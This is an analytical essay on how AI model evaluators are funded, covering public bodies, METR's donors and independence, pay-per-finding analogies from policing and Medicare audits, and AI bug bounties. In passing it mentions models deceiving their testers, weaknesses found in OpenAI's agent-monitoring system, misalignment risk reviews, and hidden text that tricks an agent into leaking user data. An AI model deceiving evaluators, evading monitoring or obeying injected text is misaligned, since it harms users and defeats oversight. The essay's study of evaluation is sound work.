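*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) uses nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries to work out which AI evaluations public bodies should run and how much capacity they would need. Its answer depends partly on how much access to the model the evaluator needs. Black-box tests use only the model's inputs and outputs, white-box tests let the evaluator examine its internal workings, and grey-box tests fall in between.

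The paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in evaluations that are critical to safety, especially grey-box and white-box ones. Private firms could run black-box tests and audits of security and governance more efficiently, under public oversight. Three considerations lead to this division:

- **How dangerous advanced AI is.** If a model helps someone build a weapon, most of the victims will be neither the developer nor its customers. Neither of them has enough reason to pay for a thorough search for that danger.
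- **How sensitive the information is.** A white-box tester may handle trade secrets, and a test for weapons knowledge may need classified material. A government can more easily give its own staff security clearance and control what they take away.
- **How much it costs to verify a developer's claims.** A public body with a fixed budget and salaried staff has less to gain than a private firm from cutting hours on expensive checks.

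The division makes sense for security audits, since many private firms already know how to do them. It's less convincing for black-box tests, because some of them also concern catastrophic dangers. A tester who can't see inside a model can still measure how well it helps a novice plan an attack with a virus, and the public has the same interest in an honest answer. The likely harm from a missed fault may be a better basis for the division than the type of access.

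Case studies are also weaker evidence than an experiment like the one in Gujarat. Other industries may have divided the work as they did because of old political bargains or because private auditors arrived first. The paper also estimates that large jurisdictions such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for auditing, as they do in nuclear safety and the life sciences. If each cost $250,000 a year, including equipment and computing, 200 employees would cost $50 million a year, while CAISSI's entire budget would pay for 40.

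*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes designing a test from running it. A government could design its own tests, work with contractors, give grants to outside organizations or leave the design to developers. The paper proposes nine criteria for choosing among candidates, applied in two steps that identify who is capable and who is suitable. A developer's own staff might be the most capable of designing a test but unsuitable because of their conflict of interest.

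Contractors could ease the shortage of staff, since a government can hire a specialist team for three months without matching private salaries for years. But a contractor may also work for the companies whose models it is hired to test. Faculty, one of the British firms that Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention as part of the network around the institute, belongs to Accenture and will evaluate Anthropic's models at Anthropic's expense. If a public body also paid Faculty to test one of those models, both evaluations would come from the same firm.

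Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help domestic evaluation firms become trusted providers and win government work. They acknowledge that this would take a political decision to widen the institute's mandate. More firms would give a government or a common fund more evaluators to choose from, but an institute responsible for promoting British firms would find it awkward to expose poor work by one of them. Another public body could promote the firms instead, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri already suggest that the UK Accreditation Service certify them.

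### Whether a law can keep politics out

Opponents of public funding argue that it frees evaluators from dependence on a client but still leaves them open to political pressure. Like a client, a minister can narrow the scope of the work, replace the people in charge or cut next year's budget. A minister may also control more of the evidence than any one client. Suppose three evaluators with different payers each have a 20% chance of softening a serious finding, and none influences the others. The chance that all three soften it is less than 1%. If a single ministry pays for all the testing, one instruction from the minister may be enough to make all three soften it.

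Supporters reply that a law can protect a public evaluator's budget and its right to publish. Developers can change the terms of a private contract at the next renewal, whereas a government has to defend a change in the law in public. A legislature could write several protections into one act:

| Source of pressure | Possible protection | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers cut or divert the money | A separate budget line, fixed for several years | The legislature can change the law |
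| Officials delay or edit a report | A publication deadline, with a public note of anything removed for security | Officials may define security too broadly |
| The government fires the director or leaves the post empty | A fixed term, limited grounds for dismissal and an automatic successor | Ministers may appoint a loyal director at the start |
| A developer refuses access | Testing as a condition of sale | Another government may forbid the developer to share the model |
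| Staff leave for developers | Permission to pay above normal government salaries | Developers can still offer more |

Taxpayers need some way to stop an evaluator that wastes money or tests the wrong things, and these protections make that harder. One compromise would let ministers choose the broad subjects each year, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and leave the methods, conclusions and publication to the evaluator. The law could also reserve part of the budget for subjects the evaluator chooses, so that ministers can't keep an awkward subject from being tested year after year.

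A government also has legitimate reasons to keep some results secret. A report that explains how to get weapons instructions out of a model would help attackers. The evaluator could still tell the public that it found a serious fault, when it ran the test and whether the developer had fixed the fault, and give the details only to the developer and a committee of legislators with security clearance.

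Elected representatives can demand an explanation from public bodies, a safeguard that mostly doesn't exist for private auditors. Members of Congress began asking about CAISSI's missing reports in August, but the centre still wasn't publishing its research in November. A legislature that wants the reports would do better to set a publication date in law than to rely on asking for them afterwards.

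## Paying from charitable grants and in kind

A nonprofit evaluator funded by charitable grants has no fee to lose when it criticizes a developer. But it still needs access to the developer's models, often before release, and continued support from donors. METR is the most useful example because it has published both its reviews of developers and an account of who pays for them.

### METR's donors and its rule on developers' money

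METR gets most of its money from donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The British government's AI Security Institute has also given money, and a contract with the European AI Office brings in a small part of METR's income. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies.

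METR also refuses donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier developers, according to its *Why donate?*. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from developers' employees if the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. Employees often own shares in their company, so a damaging report could cost such a donor money. Former employees and outside investors may also own shares, but the rule on the donation page doesn't mention them, so a nonprofit that copies it should add them.

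Some evaluators want to charge fees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in larger and older industries. When grants pay for everything, charities cover the cost of examining products whose makers could easily afford it. Grants can also be too small. METR has to compete with developers for researchers, and Barnes wrote that fundraising limited how many it could hire.

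### What free computing is worth

Developers usually charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. METR receives what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that an evaluator that accepts millions of dollars' worth of a company's main product can't call itself independent, even if it refuses the company's cash.

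How close a gift in kind comes to cash depends on what the evaluator would have bought anyway. Suppose a developer gives a nonprofit tokens with a list price of $2 million. If the nonprofit would otherwise have spent $2 million of its grants on tokens, the gift frees that money for salaries and is as good as cash. If it would have spent only $500,000, the gift saves it $500,000 and lets it run extra experiments.

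How the tokens are used also matters. An evaluator that uses a developer's tokens to test that developer's model is like a financial auditor using a desk at the client's office. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and Barnes wrote that several developers gave it continuing access even when it wasn't evaluating anything for them. This use is closer to a subsidy, because METR would have to pay for the work itself if the tokens stopped.

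METR's public statement on funding doesn't put a dollar value on the tokens, but MATS, a charity that trains AI safety researchers, has estimated the value of a similar gift. Its *Financial Transparency* lists access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro and Codex as a non-cash donation worth an estimated $120,000. If evaluators published a figure like that for each developer, readers could compare the gifts with an evaluator's budget and see whether one company supplies most of them.

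A donor who worries about the tokens can offer to pay for them, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model or its own internal records. Suppose donors give a nonprofit $8 million a year to test unreleased models from four developers, with $2 million for each developer's models. If a harsh report raises the chance that one developer will withdraw access by 30 percentage points, publishing it puts an average of $600,000 a year in grants at risk.

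### Depending on a few donors

A foundation influences which evaluators exist by deciding whom to fund, and it can decline to renew a grant without giving a reason. Unlike a developer, it usually has no product that an unfavorable report would damage, so the main risk is that the evaluator will study only the questions its donors find interesting, rather than that it will hide a fault.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives an example from AI safety work other than evaluation. The founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety platform, said the field had "effectively one big funder" that every applicant must convince, and that the pressure to please it leaves important work undone. He had reason to be disappointed, because the funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had turned down his request for $1 million. Still, an evaluator with an unusual idea about which danger to test would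 face the same problem.

The same essay uses Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety methods, to show how quickly funding can stop. Redwood reported $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Outsiders don't know whether a donor lost interest or a large grant simply ended. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and kept working by drawing on its assets, which had fallen to $6.5 million, enough for a little over two years at that rate. Reserves of that size give an evaluator time to publish something its main donor dislikes and then look for another donor.

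Some evaluators rely heavily on one funder. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, lists general grants from Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026 on its *Funders* page. It publishes every donation of $70,000 or more, so readers can at least see this reliance.

METR's donors are more varied, but fewer people may decide where the money goes than the number of donors suggests. Its supporters include pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, and donors who follow the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations. Ten donors with the same adviser may all stop giving at once. The mapping study of system cards also found that funding was concentrated across the whole field. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models itself, helps to fund METR too, and readers should keep this in mind if both call a model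 safe.

### The case that METR is too soft

In a September 2026 essay, Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Shortly before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that governments place inside banks. A bank supervisor has legal powers, whereas METR's team can stay only as long as Anthropic lets it. METR is also much smaller than Anthropic, with about 35 employees compared with thousands.

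The essay's charge of bias rests mostly on personal ties. Gyges quotes a METR report disclosing that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some developers' staff. Gyges writes that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic under the standards of financial auditing. METR's stated policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, but Moore and colleagues caution against relying on disclosure.

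Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had finished. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. They are right, so a strict ban on personal ties would exclude many of the best candidates. A nonprofit could instead keep people off reviews of companies where they have a partner, a close friend or a recent job.

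Gyges also tries to trace METR's grants to people with an interest in Anthropic. Gyges says that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research institute, and adds that Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR's public list of supporters includes neither RAND nor Coefficient, though it ends with "many others". Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR when it went to RAND. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* expresses just as much concern about Karnofsky's position, but found no evidence that his job at Anthropic has influenced Coefficient's grants. For now, this part of the case is a reason to ask METR for a full list of its grants, with amounts.

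METR could cheaply adopt one of the essay's suggestions, which is to hire an accounting firm to review it for conflicts of interest and to publish the result.

### The case that METR profits from alarm

Other critics suspect evaluators of the opposite bias, toward finding danger. Curi reports that METR has been criticized for its ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations can do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a possible catastrophe. METR says in its mission statement that humanity could lose control of AI systems and that the world needs early warnings. People who join or donate to such an organization probably expect it to find something dangerous. A frightening result confirms their beliefs and may also help the organization get its next grant.

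Leicht describes the field's incentives in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. Striking results about a new model's abilities get attention in the press and on social media. A headline about a model that deceived its testers reads almost the same whether the model did so in 1% of trials or 50%, so an evaluator gains little from the extra work of measuring how often it happens. The same foundations often fund both evaluators and the policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations, so opponents can say that the campaigners want to create work for organizations their own donors support.

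Developers may not mind alarming results. Leicht points out that a test showing that a model can scheme or hack also shows that it is powerful, which helps a company that wants investors to believe it is close to human-level AI. The company can encourage such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature in a system card. An evaluator that overstates dangers could therefore please both its donors and the developer. Leicht also warns that people will stop taking evaluators seriously if companies keep releasing models despite alarming results and no harm follows.

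Leicht suggests separating evaluation from campaigning by having government institutes or civil society groups hire for-profit evaluators that have no mission of their own. That would remove the donor's influence without making the developer the client. The institutes and groups would still need funding, though, and a government institute would bring political pressure.

### What METR's reviews say about both suspicions

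In May 2026 METR published a review of an Anthropic report which argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR found that the report's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to agree that the risk was very low.

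An October review of another section, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed a similar pattern. They thought the risk from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

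An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic probably would not have written these reviews. Anthropic also does not seem to have punished METR, since it gave METR's team employee-like access five months after the critical review in May. OpenAI behaved similarly. METR's *Updates* records that on 22 October a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, and OpenAI signed its agreement with METR less than a month later.

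But all three reviews agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, which is probably what the company cares about most. Anthropic can still release a model after a reviewer has called the company's reasoning weak. A soft evaluator might therefore criticize the argument freely but avoid challenging the conclusion. Suppose an honest evaluator would criticize the evidence in 80% of such reviews and a soft one in 50%. Three critical reviews would then raise a reader's confidence that the evaluator is honest from 50% to about 80%, if each review were independent of the others. If a soft evaluator would be just as critical, because the developer tolerates it, the three reviews are no evidence either way. A review that called the risk unacceptable would be much better evidence that the evaluator isn't soft, but an honest evaluator would have reason to write one only if the model really was dangerous.

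The agreement on low risk is better evidence against the charge that METR is alarmist. METR could have cited the weak survey and called the risk unknown, but it looked for other evidence instead. It has also published results that make AI look less impressive. In a randomized trial, METR (2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR presents this trial to potential donors, together with its finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months for six years. The second finding sounds more alarming, but to show that it is biased, a critic would have to find that later models progressed more slowly than METR's measurements implied, or that METR left out contrary results.

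METR's way of grading also makes exaggeration easier to spot. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* separately rates the adequacy of the information, the rigour of the analysis and METR's agreement with the claim. A reader can see that METR faulted an argument but did not conclude that the model was dangerous, and can check the agreement rating against later events.

### Reviews that nobody sees

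All this evidence comes from work that METR published. Suppose one evaluator completes eight reviews, agrees with the developer's conclusion in all of them and publishes them all. Another completes ten, disagrees in two, and those two never appear. Outsiders see the same record for both. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but didn't use it, and it removed nothing from the review. Readers can't tell from that review how often developers have used such a right elsewhere. METR (2026) lists its relationships with developers and its funding among the information it may keep confidential, so the public might never learn of an abandoned review.

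Even a published review can rest on evidence that readers can't examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an evaluator inclined to reassure or to alarm could have chosen the one that suited it, and readers couldn't have detected this from the published text alone.

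METR could partly address this problem by publishing each year how many reviews it started, how many it published and how many a developer stopped. This would reveal no secrets, and donors could make it a condition of the next grant.

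## Paying by the finding: fines, forfeiture and recovery audits

Donors, governments and common funds usually pay an evaluator the same amount whether or not it finds a fault. Paying per finding gives the evaluator a reason to keep looking, because each fault earns it more money. Most of the evidence on this comes from the United States. Police departments there often benefit from the fines they collect and the property they seize, and private auditors have kept a share of the hospital payments they recovered for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and disabled people.

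### Traffic tickets and town budgets

A town that keeps the fines from traffic tickets can issue them to raise money as well as to make roads safer. To test whether revenue affects ticketing, Garrett and Wagner (2009), in *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror*, compared tickets with local revenue in 96 North Carolina counties from 1990 to 2003. Roads don't become more dangerous just because a county collected less money the year before, so a rise in tickets after a fall in revenue would suggest a financial motive.

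The researchers estimate that when revenue was already shrinking, a 10% drop in its growth raised the growth rate of tickets by 6.4%. Ticketing did not decline in the years after revenue increased. Local officials may have come to rely on the extra income, in which case even a temporary reward for findings could be hard to withdraw.

*Political Economy at Any Speed* (Makowsky and Stratmann, 2007) models police officers who also consider who the driver is. The model predicts higher fines for drivers from out of town and for those who would find it harder to contest a ticket. Someone who lives three hours away might lose a day's work by going to court, and can't vote against the local mayor. The 2009 version uses traffic stops in 350 Massachusetts municipalities and finds that fines were more likely and larger where property tax revenue was lower.

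Neither study shows that the extra tickets were false. A driver ticketed for going four miles an hour over the limit was probably speeding, though an officer with no interest in the money might have let it pass. The extra tickets may even have prevented accidents. Makowsky and Stratmann (2008), in *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents*, point out that police tend to be stricter where accidents are common, which can make ticketing look useless or even harmful. Budget shortfalls have little to do with how dangerous the roads are, so they looked at the additional tickets that towns issued because of shortfalls, and concluded that these tickets made the roads safer. A financial reward can lead to useful enforcement even when the enforcer mainly wants the money.

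### Ferguson's police and its court

Police officers don't personally collect the money from tickets (LSE, 2023), so a town's need for revenue has to influence them some other way. The Department of Justice's *Investigation of the Ferguson Police Department* (2015) shows how this happened in Ferguson, Missouri, a city of about 21,000 people.

Ferguson relied increasingly on fines to balance its budget. Its court collected $1.38 million in fines and fees in the 2010 financial year, about an eighth of the city's general fund revenue. For 2015, the city budgeted for $3.09 million, nearly a quarter. City officials set revenue targets and pressed the police to meet them. In 2013, the finance director expected court fees to rise by about 7.5% and asked the police chief whether his officers could deliver 10%, and the chief said they could try.

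Supervisors passed this pressure on to officers. They posted lists of how many tickets each officer had written, considered productivity in promotions, and in one evaluation told an officer to average 28 tickets a month. The city issued about 90,000 citations and summonses between July 2010 and June 2014. It issued nearly 50% more in the last year than in the first, but charges for serious offences such as assault and drunk driving stayed roughly constant.

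Some officers competed to see who could write the most tickets during a single stop, and at least one wrote fourteen. AI testers paid per report could similarly pad their totals. The fines could also take money that drivers needed for repairs. One senior officer asked why drivers with broken headlights couldn't spend their limited money on fixing them instead of paying the city. Funders of AI findings could avoid this problem by tying part of the reward to whether the report helps the developer fix the fault.

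An independent court might have restrained the police, but Ferguson's court was part of the police department. The court's staff worked in the police station and reported to the chief, and the city council elected the judge for two-year terms. In 2012 a council member opposed reappointing the judge, saying he didn't listen to testimony. The city manager supported reappointing him and wrote that the city could not afford any decrease in fines.

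The court issued over 9,000 arrest warrants in 2013, largely in cases that began with minor violations. One woman who parked illegally once in 2007 received two tickets and a $151 fine, plus fees. By the end of 2014 she had spent six days in jail and paid $550, and she still owed $541. Black residents made up 67% of the population but received 90% of the citations, and the Department of Justice concluded that intentional discrimination was part of the reason.

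Ferguson is only one city, and investigators went there because of a crisis, so it can't show how common these practices are. But scholars of public finance, writing in Fortune (2023), report that judges in other cities with budget deficits also often add penalties to unpaid tickets to raise revenue. A developer that judges reports about its own model has the opposite bias, toward dismissing them.

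### Police who keep what they seize

Under civil asset forfeiture, American police can seize cash, cars and other property that they suspect is connected to a crime, without convicting the owner. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) explains that owners generally have to sue to get their property back and have no right to a publicly funded lawyer. At the time, someone contesting a seizure in Illinois usually had to post a bond of $100 or 10% of the property's value, whichever was greater. Few owners sue, so police seldom lose money by seizing property from an innocent person.

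In most states police can keep much of what they seize, and federal law gives them another way to claim a share, but the counties that fund them can respond by giving them less. In *Finders Keepers*, Baicker and Jacobson (2004) compared seizures under the federal programme with the following year's police budgets in 48 states. They estimated that counties cut police budgets by about $1.55 for every dollar seized. The estimate fell to 95 cents and became statistically uncertain when they allowed for different trends in each state. Cuts after seizures under state programmes seemed smaller, at 25 to 40 cents per dollar, but these estimates could be due to chance.

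Police seized more where they could keep more of the money after any county budget cuts. In the five states with data on state seizures, police seized an average of $1.14 per resident a year under state law. A legal share for police ten percentage points higher was associated with another 19 cents per resident, plus a further 9 cents where counties made relatively small budget cuts. None of these states changed its sharing rule during the period, so the result depends on comparing five states that may differ in other ways. Still, it is what one would expect. If a foundation pays an evaluator a $50,000 bonus for its findings and then cuts its next grant by $50,000, the evaluator has no financial reason to look for more.

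The reward also affected which offenders police pursued. Where police could keep more of the money, a smaller share of their drug arrests were for selling. Baicker and Jacobson mention that in the 1980s New York police had orders to put roadblocks on the southbound side of a motorway, where drug buyers carried cash, instead of the northbound side, where sellers carried drugs. But the published version, *Finders keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson, 2007), also reports that heroin prices rose, which suggests that the extra policing made the drug more costly to supply.

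Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok used data on 31 million arrests in 36 states from 2002 to 2012 to test whether budget deficits had a different effect on arrests in states where police could keep at least half of what they seized. They found no significant difference for drug arrests overall. But for Black and Hispanic people, deficits were followed by more drug arrests in these states relative to the others, while arrests of white people showed no such pattern.

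This was mostly because arrests fell in the other states. The estimates suggest that deficits reduced drug arrests of Black people where police couldn't keep the money and had almost no effect on them where police could. Police couldn't keep the money in only five of the 36 states, so the evidence for the comparison is weaker than a sample of 31 million arrests might suggest.

Makowsky and colleagues expect police to respond most to financial incentives where they can choose how many offenders to find. Police can make more drug arrests by looking harder, but the number of murders limits how many murderers they can arrest. Police may also prefer targets with little money or political influence. An AI tester who could choose among developers might likewise concentrate on small companies that can't afford to dispute a report. *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government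 Service* (Goldstein, Sances and You, 2020) examines the related question of whether collecting revenue makes police worse at investigating crime.

### How Medicare's recovery auditors earned their fees

The closest match to an AI auditor on a contingency fee is a Medicare recovery auditor, a private firm that looks for payments Medicare should not have made. Four firms covered the country, each with its own region. In 2011 Medicare allowed them to challenge hospital stays that they considered medically unnecessary, and the total they reclaimed rose from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in 2012. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, describes the usual procedure:

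1. The auditor ran its own software on Medicare's payment records to flag suspicious hospital stays.
2. A nurse or medical coder working for the auditor requested the hospital's documents and decided whether Medicare had paid the wrong amount.
3. The auditor sent the hospital a letter giving its reasons and the amount to repay. The hospital owed no additional fine.
4. The hospital could ask the auditor to reconsider, then appeal to higher levels.
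5. The auditor received between 9% and 12.5% of the money reclaimed after appeals, depending on the firm.

In 2011, 57% of these reviews found no error, 37% found that Medicare had paid too much, and 6% found that it had paid too little. The auditors had to cover the cost of fruitless reviews with what they earned from successful ones, so they had good reason to choose cases carefully. Medicare didn't have to judge how hard they were working.

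An auditor lost its fee if a hospital won on appeal, but this discouraged false findings only if hospitals were likely to appeal. Suppose an auditor spends $100 reviewing a $10,000 stay and wrongly rejects it, for a 10% fee of $1,000. (The figures in this example and the next are illustrative.) If hospitals appeal 30% of such decisions and win 90% of those appeals, the auditor keeps its fee 73% of the time and makes an average profit of $630. If hospitals appealed every time, the fee would average $100, just enough to cover the review.

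People can also give very different figures for how often hospitals won, depending on what they count. Suppose auditors reject 1,000 payments, hospitals appeal 300 of those rejections, and hospitals have won 100 of the 150 appeals decided so far. Hospitals have overturned 10% of all the rejections, 33% of those they appealed and 67% of those decided on appeal. An auditor will prefer the 10% figure, and a hospital association will prefer the 67% figure.

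None of the three percentages shows how many rejections were wrong. Hospitals probably appeal the cases they expect to win, but they may also accept a wrong decision because contesting it would cost too much. Settlements make the record even harder to interpret. In August 2014 Medicare offered to return part of the money if hospitals dropped their appeals, and cases settled this way left no ruling on who was right. Anyone judging an AI auditor by its reversed findings should ask for all three percentages and the number of settlements.

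Many disputes were hard to settle because the standard was unclear. RTI, a research institute, explains that Medicare's rules were sometimes vague about what counted as medically necessary, so clinicians working for the contractors had to fill in the gaps. The firms that earned money from finding violations therefore also helped to decide what a violation was. Medicare introduced a clearer test in 2013. If a patient's time in hospital included two midnights, Medicare presumed that the stay was necessary and auditors could not challenge it on those grounds. Medicare had greatly reduced the audits by 2015, when it paused the programme to look into complaints from hospitals and others in the industry.

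### What the Medicare audits saved and cost

Shi estimated the effect of the audits by comparing hospitals near the borders between the firms' regions. These hospitals were similar in many ways, but some had a much more aggressive auditor than others. Raising the share of stays audited in 2011 by one percentage point reduced a hospital's Medicare admissions by about 2% over the next two years. Most of the reduction was in stays of two days or less, the type Medicare was most concerned about.

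Every dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29. Between 72% and 89% of the savings came from stays that hospitals no longer provided, and the rest from money the auditors reclaimed. Shi estimates total savings of about $9.3 billion between 2011 and 2015, though this assumes that hospitals near the borders were representative of those elsewhere.

These savings would be less welcome if hospitals had turned away patients who needed treatment. Shi tested this using the two-midnight rule and records from Florida. A patient who arrived just after midnight was less likely to stay for two midnights than one who arrived just before, so the admission was more likely to be audited. Once the rule took effect, hospitals admitted slightly fewer of the patients who came after midnight, but these patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. This suggests that the admissions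 hospitals stopped making were mostly unnecessary, although the records don't show whether patients died after going home.

Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Medicare spent only $34 to $42 to save that amount, so hospitals bore about five times as much of the cost. Most of their spending came in a single burst in 2011, partly for software that helped staff judge whether a patient needed to be admitted. Such software is more useful than paperwork for an appeal, but Medicare's budget still leaves out most of the cost. Paying for AI findings could similarly look cheap to a fund even if developers' engineers spent weeks answering reports.

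The study is strong evidence that these audits saved money, but it doesn't show that contingency fees worked better than salaries or flat fees, because all four firms earned them. Auditors also earned a share of the payments they reclaimed but nothing for preventing unnecessary stays, which was the larger part of the benefit. As hospitals became more careful, the auditors had fewer mistakes to find. Bova and colleagues found the same problem in their model of regulators paid only for catching unsafe behaviour. A payer could therefore combine a flat fee for the audit with a smaller payment for each confirmed fault.

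### Whistleblowers and the move to salaries

Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower can sue a company on the US government's behalf for defrauding the government and receive a share of the money recovered. The share is normally 15% to 25% if the Justice Department takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. The complaint initially stays secret while the department investigates.

This system protects better against false findings than forfeiture does. The whistleblower earns nothing unless the case leads to a judgment or a settlement, and the company can defend itself before a judge who has no share in the proceeds. If the whistleblower pursues a clearly frivolous case without the government, the court can order them to pay the company's legal costs. Most successful cases end in settlements, so a court doesn't always decide whether the accusation was true, but both sides negotiate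 knowing that a court could decide it.

Deterrence seems important here too. Shi cites research by Leder-Luis finding that these lawsuits prevented $7 of spending for every dollar the government received in settlements. But the lawsuits are slow and expensive, so they make sense only for large claims, and they require a fraud against the government. Lying about safety tests to win a federal contract might qualify, but selling a dangerous model only to private customers usually would not.

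American governments once paid many of their officials by the finding. In the nineteenth century, some prosecutors earned a fee for each conviction, and customs officers received a share of the fines they imposed on importers. Merchants complained that customs officers treated honest mistakes as fraud, and Congress ended the officers' shares in 1874. Federal and state governments gradually put most other officials on salaries.

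The merchants' complaint shows that paying by the finding can do harm beyond producing false findings. An importer who expects an officer to profit from any error has a reason to reveal as little as possible. AI evaluators also need cooperation, especially when they work inside a developer and ask its staff about problems that no outsider could discover. An engineer who knows an admission could earn the evaluator $20,000 may keep quiet. Pay-per-finding therefore suits outside testers better than embedded evaluators.

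### Which AI findings can support a reward

These older fields suggest three conditions for paying by the finding. Findings must be easy to verify, submitting a false one must carry a penalty, and whoever judges them must neither pay the reward nor benefit from the fault. The payer can meet the last two conditions through the contract, for example by charging a deposit for each report and hiring an outside referee. How hard a finding is to verify depends mostly on the kind of fault.

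| Finding | How a referee could check it | Suitable for pay-per-finding? |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that gets past a safeguard | Run it again on the same version of the model | Yes |
| A security flaw that exposes private data | Repeat the steps in a test system | Yes |
| A safety test that the developer promised but didn't run | Compare the promise with the developer's records | Yes, if the promise was specific |
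| A dangerous behaviour that appears once in a million uses | Run a very large number of trials | Only if the tester can show what triggers it |
| A safety argument that doesn't support its conclusion | Ask experts, who may disagree | No |
| Good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability | Review the whole search | No, because there is no fault to reward |

Even for the suitable findings, the payer has to define a fault before testing begins. A contract that rewards "harmful answers" would give testers as much room for interpretation as Medicare's auditors had with "medically necessary". The contract could instead reward a prompt that makes the model give working instructions for a listed type of attack in at least three of ten attempts. If several prompts exploit the same weakness, the referee would also have to count them as one finding.

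The main argument for paying by the finding is that it rewards effort the payer can't see. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that an evaluator on a flat fee notices an odd result that would take another 40 hours to investigate, at a cost of $150 an hour. Investigating it would reduce the evaluator's profit by $6,000. If the contract also pays $20,000 for a confirmed serious fault, the extra work is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 30% chance of confirming one. The payer doesn't need to know about the odd result or check how the evaluator spent its time.

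The same $20,000 would do little to persuade an evaluator that, as in the earlier example, expected to lose $240,000 in future business by reporting the fault. The reward works best for people who don't depend on the developer.

Medicare's auditors were paid out of the money they recovered, so a larger reward came with a larger saving. Finding a weakness in an AI model doesn't usually recover any money, so someone has to fund the reward and decide what the finding is worth. If the payer sets the reward too low, skilled testers will work on something else. If the payer sets it too high, it will attract more doubtful reports and could use up the whole budget on faults that the developer would soon have found anyway.

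## Running a bounty for faults in AI models

AI developers already pay per finding when they offer bounties, which software companies have long used to find security flaws. The developer usually writes the rules, judges the reports and pays the rewards, so a bounty is client-paid as well as pay-per-finding. It can encourage testers to overreport and give the developer ways to dismiss faults it would rather not hear about.

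### From scope to disclosure

A bounty programme has six main parts:

1. The scope lists the products and faults that qualify. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March that covers, for example, hidden text that tricks an AI agent into leaking its user's data. It excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards.
2. The severity table sets the maximum reward for each kind of fault. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward to $101,010, as Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) report in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*.
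3. Under the first-finder rule, the company pays only the first person to report a fault.
4. In triage, reviewers decide whether the fault is real, whether it is new and how serious it is. curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, had seven experienced maintainers doing this in 2025. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, writes that assessing a report could take several days.
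5. Reviewers then set the payment. At Google they can add a bonus for a good report or deduct money if attackers would find the flaw hard to use.
6. Disclosure rules determine who may learn about the fault. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts every prompt, finding and message under a confidentiality agreement.

The developer can avoid paying at almost any of these steps. It can exclude an awkward subject from the bounty, rate a serious fault as minor or call a new fault a duplicate. If a confidentiality agreement also stops the tester from publishing, outsiders can't judge whether the decision was fair. A developer that often treats testers this way will probably lose the skilled ones to other programmes, though testers may take a while to notice the pattern.

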